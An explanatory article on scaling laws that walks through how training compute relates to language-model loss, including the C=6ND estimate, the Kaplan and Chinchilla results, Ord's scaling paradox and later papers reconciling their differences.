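# Does more computing power produce better AI and faster progress? What the scaling-law evidence shows

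## The argument step by step, and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. ChatGPT and other chatbots run on such models, as do most AI systems that write software. Companies train a model by running an enormous amount of text through it on expensive, specialized chips and adjusting it along the way to improve its predictions. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A common argument for spending this much is that more computers let AI systems learn more patterns, and that AI therefore progresses faster.

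That argument contains five separate claims, and any of them could fail while the ones before it hold:

1. More chips allow more training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model.
2. More training compute lowers the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text.
3. A model with lower loss has learned more of the patterns in the text.
4. A model that has learned more patterns is more skilled at tasks people care about, such as answering questions or writing code.
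5. More skill each year amounts to faster progress.

The claim about progress is about how fast AI improves, which makes it harder to establish than it looks. A company that doubled its training compute once would get one better model. For models to keep improving, compute or something else has to keep growing.

### Who has argued this, and what critics reject

The broadest version of the argument comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Sutton (2019), which draws on seventy years of AI research. Sutton argued that because computation keeps getting cheaper, methods that can use more of it eventually beat methods that depend on human knowledge. In chess, researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search instead. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech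 recognition and computer vision. His claim covers both search during a game and learning beforehand, but it does not predict loss or how much skill a given amount of compute produces.

Gwern made a more specific argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. The strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can simply train larger networks and more sophisticated behavior will emerge. Gwern thought text prediction was enough to drive this because a model that has already learned spelling and grammar can only improve further by picking up facts and reasoning. In the weak form, which he attributed to the AI company DeepMind, compute helps people search for the right algorithms, but they still have to find them piece by piece. He admitted that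 the case for text prediction had long felt to him like "a magic trick", because it left open how much text or compute would be needed. GPT-3 persuaded him that the amounts were feasible.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, is a recent proponent of this argument. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he says that the many techniques in modern AI mostly make use of intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He proposes that developers compare their models by loss.

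Critics can accept that loss falls. nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, accepted that more compute and data would lower it, that it might keep falling until only true randomness remained, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities. He rejected the assumption that models get smarter *fast enough to matter*. Companies will pay for a noticeable gain in intelligence if it takes ten times the compute, but if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times, the theory could be right and have no practical consequence. He raised the possibility that most of the valuable abilities depend on the last tiny reduction in loss, which no feasible computer would reach.

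A more recent objection is that loss covers only the first stage of training. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed Pachocki's proposal but pointed out that loss therefore misses "at least half the picture". Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, argues that two models can predict text equally well and still differ in ability, because developers have improved the later stages. On this view, those later stages also add skill, so a rise in skill doesn't prove that loss has fallen.

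### How a model learns, and how to compute its loss

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and its size, N, is how many parameters it has. The model trains on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and D is the number of these tokens.

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how a language model is trained. The parameters start at random values. The model processes a sequence of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that came next and computes the loss. It then works backward through the network to find which direction of change in each parameter would have reduced the loss, and moves each parameter slightly in that direction. These steps repeat over the whole body of text. Any regularities the parameters come to encode are there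 because they helped with prediction; nobody enters rules of grammar or facts about history. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Developers then train the base model further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and receives rewards for success.

A short example shows what the loss is. Take the sentence "Rain fell all night", count each word as one token, and suppose the model gives these probabilities to the words that actually follow:

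| Text so far | Next token | Probability (made up) | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | fell | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Rain fell | all | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Rain fell all | night | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 2.00. Perplexity is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, here 7.4. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among about seven equally likely tokens. If more training raised the probability of "all" from 0.05 to 0.20, the loss would fall to 1.54 and the perplexity to 4.6. The log-perplexity in OpenAI's charts is the same quantity as the loss. Raschka (2026) notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss measures prediction, not success at tasks.

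*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 10.8. No model can reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After the words "She was born in", even a perfect reader often cannot know the year. Researchers call the lowest achievable loss the irreducible loss. They also measure loss on text that the model did not train on, since a model could otherwise score well by memorizing. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their 23 billion tokens for this.

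Loss figures from different developers are hard to compare, partly because their models can divide the same text into different tokens. Suppose another model's vocabulary treats "all night" as a single token, and the model gives it a probability of 0.025, which is 0.05 times 0.50. Both models then assign the sentence the same probability. But the second model's loss is 3.00 instead of 2.00, because the same total is averaged over two predictions instead of three. thezvi raises this as one difficulty for any shared standard, along with differences in the text that developers test on. Some authors also use logarithms to base 2, which give the loss in bits, or average over characters instead of tokens.

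### Where C = 6ND comes from

Training compute, C, is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. C can be estimated with a simple rule from the model's size and the amount of training data.

Nearly all the work in a language model consists of multiplying numbers by parameters and adding up the results. To make a prediction at one token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2N operations. The backward pass, which finds the adjustments, costs twice that. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the factor of two from calculus. Each layer of the network needs one calculation of how the loss depends on its parameters and another of how the loss depends on its inputs,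 because the layer before it needs that second result to compute its own adjustments. Each of the two calculations is as large as the forward pass. The total is 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token, and over D tokens:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model from a Chinese developer, makes a good test case because the necessary figures are public. DeepSeek lists 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. The model is a "mixture of experts", meaning that it sends each token through only a few of its many parallel parts. Only the active parameters do any arithmetic, so they are the ones to count, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* advises. The training text came to 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The estimate is therefore

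6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Anyone who used the full 1.6 trillion parameters would get a figure about 33 times too high.

The result is approximate and covers only pretraining. The rule also leaves out the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. This computation increases per token as the text gets longer, but the textbook chapter calculates that for a large model of standard design it starts to dominate only in passages longer than about 64,000 tokens.

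### Chips owned, chips in a training run, and everything else

Chips and training compute are related by a simple product. Operations in a run equal the number of chips, times the operations each chip really performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds, as EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* sets out. "Really" matters, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that pretraining gets 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed, which for the Nvidia H800 chip is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At 30%, the DeepSeek estimate works out to 10,000 such chips running for 38 days. (What hardware DeepSeek really used is a separate matter.)

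Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to computing power equal in total to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H800. If all of it could work on one run at the same 30%, the DeepSeek calculation would take about five hours.

No company uses its chips that way. In 2025 about half of OpenAI's computing went to serving its roughly one billion users. The other half went to research and development, and probably only a small part of that was used to train finished models, judging by the previous year. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, roughly 10% of it on final training runs. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they found shares of 23% and 12%. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and models that were never released. These are shares of spending.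 The final runs' share of actual operations is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

Three quantities therefore need separate names: the stock of chips, the compute used in one training run, and the compute used in all development. The last two can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* reports that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than the one for the earlier GPT-4.5, although total development compute was probably higher for GPT-5. Chip ownership is a poor guide to how much compute a developer uses, since OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, rent almost all their hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing probably goes to someone other than the leading developers. Rising chip sales make larger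 training runs possible, but they are weak evidence that any particular run has grown.

### Power laws and straight lines

Researchers usually describe the relation between compute and loss as a power law, which means that multiplying compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. The formula is L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to measurements. A formula fitted this way is called a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues fitted laws of this form for model size, data and compute.

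Here is an invented case with a = 4 and b = 0.1, in arbitrary units of compute:

| Compute | Loss | Logarithm of compute (base 10) | Logarithm of loss (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 | 0.602 |
| 10 | 3.18 | 1 | 0.502 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 2 | 0.402 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 3 | 0.302 |

Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 21%. In the two columns of logarithms, each increase of 1 on the left comes with a drop of exactly 0.1 on the right, so the plotted points lie on a straight line. Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives log L = log a − b × log C, which is the equation of a line with slope −b. This is why charts of scaling laws have logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal multiples.

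Each step to the right on such a chart takes ten times as much compute as the one before but lowers the loss by less, with drops of 0.82 in the first step, 0.65 in the second and 0.52 in the third. A casual reader can therefore mistake the line for steady improvement. The line also cannot continue forever, because a pure power law heads toward zero and the loss cannot fall below the irreducible loss. Many researchers therefore add a constant E for that floor and write L = E + a × C^(−b). In this form, only the part of the loss above E gives a straight line.

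Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a scaling law may summarize how models behave without supplying a full causal mechanism. Extending the fitted line to a computer ten times larger than any yet in use is therefore a forecast, and confidence in it has to come from how accurate earlier forecasts of the same kind were.

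## How prediction error falls as training compute grows

The best-known evidence for the second claim, that more training compute lowers a model's loss, is the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. Other researchers had found power laws relating performance to the amount of data as early as 2001, and in 2017 Hestness and colleagues studied how model size and data scale together. They found that data had to grow faster than model size, while Kaplan and colleagues found that it could grow more slowly, a difference that turned out to be important.

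### What Kaplan and colleagues measured

The experiments used Transformers, the network design behind the GPT models. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion. These counts exclude the embedding parameters, which turn each token and its position into a list of numbers, because the trends were cleaner without them. The training text ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens and came from WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. A page was included only if the post linking to it had at least three points from other users, a rough sign that someone had found the page interesting. A typical training run adjusted the model's parameters 250,000 times and processed about half a million tokens before each adjustment.

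To isolate the effect of size, the team trained models of different sizes on the full dataset until they had nearly stopped improving. For data, they took one model of about 700 million parameters, trained it on subsets of the text, and stopped each run when the loss on unseen text stopped falling. For compute, they looked for the model size that reached the lowest loss on each budget. Each experiment gave a power law:

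- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 for parameters
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 for tokens of data
- L = (2.7 × 10²⁸ / C)^0.050 for training compute in FLOP

The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how much each input helps:

| Input | Exponent | Loss falls, if input doubles | Loss falls, if input grows tenfold | Increase needed to halve the loss |
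|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5.1% | 16% | about 9,100 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 6.4% | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3.4% | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |

The last figure in the compute row follows from the first. Each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.050), or about 0.966, so halving the loss takes 20 doublings, or 2²⁰ (1,048,576) times as much compute. Compute has the smallest exponent because any increase has to cover both a larger model and more text.

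Each tenfold increase in compute also lowers the loss by a smaller absolute amount than the one before. The compute formula gives a loss of 2.96 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2.64 at 10²⁰ and 2.35 at 10²¹.

The shape of the network made little difference to the loss. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. Only models with extreme shapes, such as a single layer, clearly departed from the trend. This supports the view that scale matters more than careful design, but only among Transformers. The team also trained LSTMs, an older kind of network, which predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as Transformers did but predicted later ones less well.

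The trend also held on text from other sources. Models trained only on WebText2 had a somewhat higher loss on books and Wikipedia than on WebText2 itself, but both losses fell in parallel as the models grew.

### The condition that the argument usually drops

Each of the three laws holds only when the other inputs are not holding the model back. Kaplan and colleagues combined size and data in one formula:

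L = [(N₀ / N)^(0.076/0.103) + D₀ / D]^0.103

Here N₀ is 6.4 × 10¹³ and D₀ is 1.8 × 10¹³. (The exponent for data is slightly different because this was a separate fit.) The formula adds a term that shrinks as the model grows to one that shrinks as the data grows. Once one term is much smaller than the other, shrinking it further does almost nothing. Putting in numbers from the range they tested gives these losses:

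| Parameters | Loss with 1 billion tokens | Loss with 23 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| 100 million | 2.96 | 2.77 |
| 1 billion | 2.79 | 2.37 |

With plenty of text, increasing a model from 100 million to 1 billion parameters cuts its loss by 15%. With only 1 billion tokens of text, the same increase cuts the loss by less than 6%, although each pass over the text still takes ten times as much compute. Even an infinitely large model trained on those tokens would only reach a loss of 2.74. Zhao calls such a model data-limited. A capacity-limited model, by contrast, is too small to represent what it could learn from more text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times more data to avoid a penalty from having too little.

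The 3.4% reduction per doubling assumes that the developer picks the best model size for each budget, has enough text to train it, and uses an efficient number of tokens for each adjustment to the model. Kaplan and colleagues had measured an exponent of 0.057 before correcting for the number of tokens per adjustment. A company that doubles its chips and trains a larger model on the same text can get a much smaller reduction. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes dividing compute between model size and data as the core of the subject, and Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide it later needed correcting.

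### What a loss floor changes

The formulas above have no term for irreducible loss, the floor below which loss cannot fall. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their lines had to flatten eventually, but they saw no sign of it in their data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included a floor in their 2022 study, known as Chinchilla, and estimated it at 1.69. The loss above that floor fell with an exponent of about 0.154, three times the earlier figure of 0.050.

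The two results look contradictory, but Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, explain that they measure different things. The steeper exponent applies only to the part of the loss above the floor. A power law without a floor, fitted to the Chinchilla data, also comes out at about 0.05. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.50, of which 0.81 is above the floor:

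| Compute | Loss with exponent 0.050 and no floor | Loss with exponent 0.154 and a floor of 1.69 | Part above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.81 |
| 10 times | 2.23 | 2.26 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 times | 1.77 | 1.97 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1.25 | 1.79 | 0.10 |

The formulas give nearly the same prediction for the first tenfold increase in compute, but they differ further out. If there is a floor, the total loss can never halve from 2.50, however much compute is used. The outlook is better for the part of the loss that a model could still remove, which halves with about 90 times the compute, rather than the million times needed to halve the loss under the formula without a floor.

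Which of these readings is useful depends on the level of the floor, which nobody can measure directly. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving the floor out of a fit can understate the exponent by more than a factor of two, but including it requires guessing its value. When Ferbach and colleagues allowed different values for the floor on one set of training runs, the best-fitting exponent moved from 0.048 to 0.074.

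### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that these are terrible returns. His "scaling paradox" is that people credit scaling laws with the rapid progress of AI, even though the laws describe an extremely inefficient process. Ord measures accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. By that measure, compute has to grow with the 20th power of accuracy, and computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the computation it required grew that steeply. He thinks better training methods make little difference, because they divide the compute required by some factor but don't change the exponent.

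Ferbach and colleagues found some evidence for that last point when they compared five optimizers, the procedures for adjusting a model's parameters. The standard optimizer needed up to 40% more compute than the best one to reach the same loss, but the fitted exponents at large scale were nearly identical.

*thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, a reader's response, takes the paradox to mean that progress will stall fairly soon unless the next models speed up AI research or someone finds a new way to scale. Ord's own conclusion is milder, since he accepts that steeply rising costs can still be worth paying if the resulting systems are valuable enough. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that the compute in a scaling law is an abstract count of the work a model does, so the practical burden also depends on how efficiently developers can get that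 work done.

The main reply to Ord is that small drops in loss can bring large gains in skill. This is plausible partly because a percentage change in loss is a poor guide to how much a model has improved. Loss is an average of logarithms, so small differences per token multiply over a passage. If tenfold compute lowers the loss from 2.50 to 2.23, a 100-token passage becomes hundreds of billions of times more probable under the better model. But neither that number nor Ord's 20th power measures skill, because both depend on a choice of scale and the loss curve doesn't show which scale tracks ability.

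Kaplan and colleagues gave a better reason. If much of the loss is noise that no model can predict, only the loss above that floor matters, and even a small decrease in it might be a significant improvement in quality. They also compared loss to the size of an economy, which grows smoothly and doesn't show which inventions produced the growth.

GPT-3 is an example of a small drop in loss accompanying a large gain in ability. Ord estimates that it used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, which would lower the loss by only 19% under the scaling law with an exponent of 0.050. Yet GPT-3 could do so much more than GPT-2 that it persuaded Gwern of the scaling hypothesis.

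That is one favorable case, judged after the fact. To answer Ord properly, someone has to measure skill separately from loss and show that it keeps rising over the range of losses developers can afford to reach. The shape of the loss curve can't settle this, because it is just as compatible with nost's scenario, in which valuable abilities stay out of reach. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would mean better performance on language tasks.

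More recent work gives the reply some support. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports an average error of less than 3 percentage points in forecasts of task accuracy for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those used in the fit. Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, before any reinforcement learning.

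### How far the trend has held

Ferbach and colleagues collected the exponents from earlier studies, along with the largest amount of compute in each. Converted to FLOP, some of their figures are:

| Study | Largest compute (FLOP) | Exponent, no floor | Exponent above a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 2 × 10²¹ | 0.050 | |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.048 | |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 3 × 10²¹ | 0.05 | 0.154 |
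| GPT-4, 2023 | over 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.067 | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek, 2024 | 4.5 × 10²³ | 0.048 | |

(They read the GPT-4 and DeepSeek exponents off published charts, so these are approximate.)

GPT-3 extended the trend to roughly 160 times the compute of the original study, and GPT-4 to more than 1,800 times. The GPT-4 result is more convincing because it included a forecast. OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used the fit to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code accurately. Without a floor, the fit to the same points is visibly worse.

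Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down at around 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, because at about that point their compute law would predict a lower loss than their data law allowed. GPT-4 was trained with more compute than the central estimate, and the 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP estimated earlier for DeepSeek V4-Pro is 11 times that estimate. The two laws conflicted because Kaplan and colleagues assumed that developers would increase training data only slowly as compute grew. Later work revised that part of their advice.

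OpenAI's newest loss figures don't test the relation between loss and compute, although they look like even stronger confirmation of it. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the company's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI plotted the loss against dates, and Raschka is among those who would like to see it plotted against training compute.

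The power law is a pattern observed over this range, and there is still no accepted explanation of where it must stop. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of their laws, which made it hard to know when to trust the laws. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports power laws of nearly the same quality, and sometimes better, for models trained on random walks, sequences produced by hopping at random between connected points. The cause of the pattern is therefore probably not specific to human language.

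Other curves fit the data too. Ferbach and colleagues matched their own runs more closely by adding two power laws together, a steep one that dominates at small scale and a much flatter one, with an exponent of about 0.03, that dominates at larger scale. At their largest runs, the two formulas differ by only about 0.02 in loss. Extrapolated to a thousand times more compute, the single law gives a loss of about 1.92 and the double one about 2.00, and closing that gap would take roughly three times as much compute.

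## How to divide compute between model size and data

A developer with a fixed budget of training compute has to decide how large a model to train. Because C = 6ND, that choice also determines how much text the model trains on. A budget of 6 × 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, or one with 1 trillion parameters on only 100 billion tokens. The compute-optimal split avoids both a model too small to make use of its text and one so large that the budget runs out early in its training.

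Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most of any increase in compute should go into a larger model. In their fit, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that both should grow as roughly C^0.5. The difference compounds quickly:

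| Increase in compute | Parameters (Kaplan) | Tokens (Kaplan) | Parameters (Hoffmann) | Tokens (Hoffmann) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

By 2022 the industry had largely acted on the earlier advice. Models kept growing, while the amount of text stayed near 300 billion tokens:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
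|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

DeepMind trained Chinchilla (last row) to test the new advice. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a widely used rule of thumb.

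### Three ways of finding the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best split.

The training-curve method used a fixed set of model sizes and varied the length of training. Each size had four runs, the longest 16 times as long as the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, the researchers found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had trained on so far. They fitted power laws to these values to get the two exponents, one for model size and one for tokens.

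For the equal-compute method, the researchers trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. On a chart of loss against model size, the runs for one budget form a U-shaped curve. Loss rises on the left because the models are too small and on the right because they were trained on too little text. The researchers fitted a parabola to each curve and took the model size at its lowest point as the best for that budget.

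The formula-fitting method used all the runs at once. It assumes that the loss is a sum of three parts:

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

E is the irreducible loss. The size term, A / N^a, is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and it would remain however long the model trained. The data term, B / D^b, is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens, when the model has had a limited number of adjustments on a limited sample of text. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

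The best split follows from the formula with a little algebra. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and uses 1% less text, which leaves the compute unchanged. The size term falls by about a percent of itself (0.34%, with the published value), and the data term rises by about b percent of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel:

a × (A / N^a) = b × (B / D^b)

Combining this with C = 6ND shows that the best N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, both exponents are one half, and the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every compute budget.

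All three methods gave exponents near one half:

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Best number of tokens for a 67-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.5 trillion |
| Equal compute | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.7 trillion |
| Formula fitting | 0.46 | 0.54 | 4.1 trillion |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | |

In the last column, though, formula fitting gives a text requirement more than twice as large as the other two methods do, a discrepancy that went unexplained until 2024.

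### Gopher against Chinchilla

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used about as much compute as the team now planned to spend on Chinchilla. The two models therefore make a natural experiment on the split. The published formula predicts their losses as follows:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
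| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size term | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data term | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Shrinking the model to a quarter of its size adds 0.03 to the loss, but the extra text removes 0.09. (Chinchilla's compute is 17% higher by this rule, which accounts for less than 0.01 of the difference.)

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly against Gopher's 60.0%. That was already above the 63.4% that a group of competitive forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. Chinchilla was ahead in 51 subjects and behind in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a varied collection of language problems, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. The gains were smaller on tests of common sense. Chinchilla scored 80.8%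 against 79.2% on HellaSwag, and the two models tied on PIQA. Chinchilla also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a model more than seven times its size, on most of the tests they had in common.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues had also switched Chinchilla to a better optimizer, stored its parameters more precisely during training and changed the mix of text. They found that the first two changes by themselves improved smaller models. They also warned that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have been trained on some of the test passages, so they gave less weight to the language-modeling scores. A cleaner test compared two smaller models with the same proportions, each trained with 10²¹ FLOP. The model with 2.8 billion parameters finished with a lower loss than the one with the 4.7 billion that Kaplan's law recommended.

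### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues had a reasonable explanation for the gap, but two papers from 2024 found that it accounts for only a small part. They blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, which brings the loss down toward the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so if they read off a model's loss partway through, the learning rate was still high and the loss was higher than a properly planned short run would have achieved.

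Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the difference between the two teams' results to how they counted parameters. Hoffmann's team included the embedding parameters, which Kaplan and colleagues had left out. The embedding parameters grow only as about the cube root of the other parameters, so the choice hardly matters in a large model, but they make up a large share of a small one. With a vocabulary like Chinchilla's, they are about half the total when the rest of the model has 10 million parameters, and less than 5% when it has 1 billion.

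Leaving out embedding parameters raises the estimated exponent for the best model size. In a very small model, total size grows as the cube root of the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues counted. Measured in those parameters, the size term in the loss falls as if its exponent, a, were only a third as large. The exponent for the best model size is b/(a+b), where b is the exponent for data, so a smaller a raises it. With corrected values of a and b, it rises from 0.51 to 0.76.

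Pearce and Song checked this by simulating 20 training runs from Chinchilla's formula, using the range of model sizes that Kaplan and colleagues had used and leaving out embedding parameters. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which fitted values they used. They also trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters each. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

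Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, took a more experimental route. They copied Kaplan's setup as closely as they could, then corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs on two collections of web text. Their starting point was Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88. (The familiar 0.73 includes a later adjustment for the number of tokens per parameter update.)

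| Setup | Exponent on RefinedWeb | Exponent on OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's setup | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Also count the output layer's compute | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate over each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The output layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Ignoring it understates the compute used in a run by about 10% for the larger models in the study and about 90% for the smallest.

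Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the entire best training run for some small models. Small models therefore needed extra text to finish the warmup, and after that the best amount of text seemed to grow slowly. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the model's number of parameters.

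The last correction was mainly to the number of tokens processed before each adjustment of the model's weights. Kaplan and colleagues used half a million, which gives a small model on a small compute budget only a few hundred adjustments. With this correction added to the earlier ones, the fitted law predicted a model size within 15% of Chinchilla's for Chinchilla's budget. The learning rate stayed constant in that final experiment, so gradually lowering it can't explain the exponent of one half.

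The two papers give different weights to the causes of the errors, partly because one tried to explain an exponent of 0.73 and the other an exponent of 0.88. Both conclude that the errors came from small models and shrink as models grow.

*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) reports the same problem in unusual models whose artificial neurons send on-or-off pulses. The models had between 58 million and 1 billion parameters, of which the vocabulary made up 15% to 67%. The same training runs gave an exponent of 0.75 without any vocabulary parameters, 0.62 with only the output layer's included, and 0.56 with all of them counted. The choice of which parameters to count therefore changed the exponent by almost as much as the difference between Kaplan's and Chinchilla's. The study is small, with only four compute budgets, and using two of the four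 lowers the last figure to 0.45.

### Errors in the fitted formula

The Chinchilla analysis also contained mistakes. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce its formula fit without the original data. They recovered data on 245 training runs from a chart in the DeepMind paper, reading each run's model size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's color. They excluded five outlier models trained on very little text for their size.

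The published formula fitted these points badly. The original paper also gave a suspiciously narrow range for the exponent on model size, 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

They found two causes. The fitting program had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, so it stopped before it reached the best fit. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this mistake. The paper had also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because D is so large, this rounding inflates the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens.

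The corrected formula is

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

and it gives an exponent of 0.51 for model size. It also explains why formula fitting had called for so much more text than the other methods. The published values imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget, although DeepMind had used 20. The balance condition from earlier makes this visible. With the published values, a times Chinchilla's size term is 0.028 and b times its data term is 0.046, so the formula still favors more text. With the corrected values both come to 0.028.

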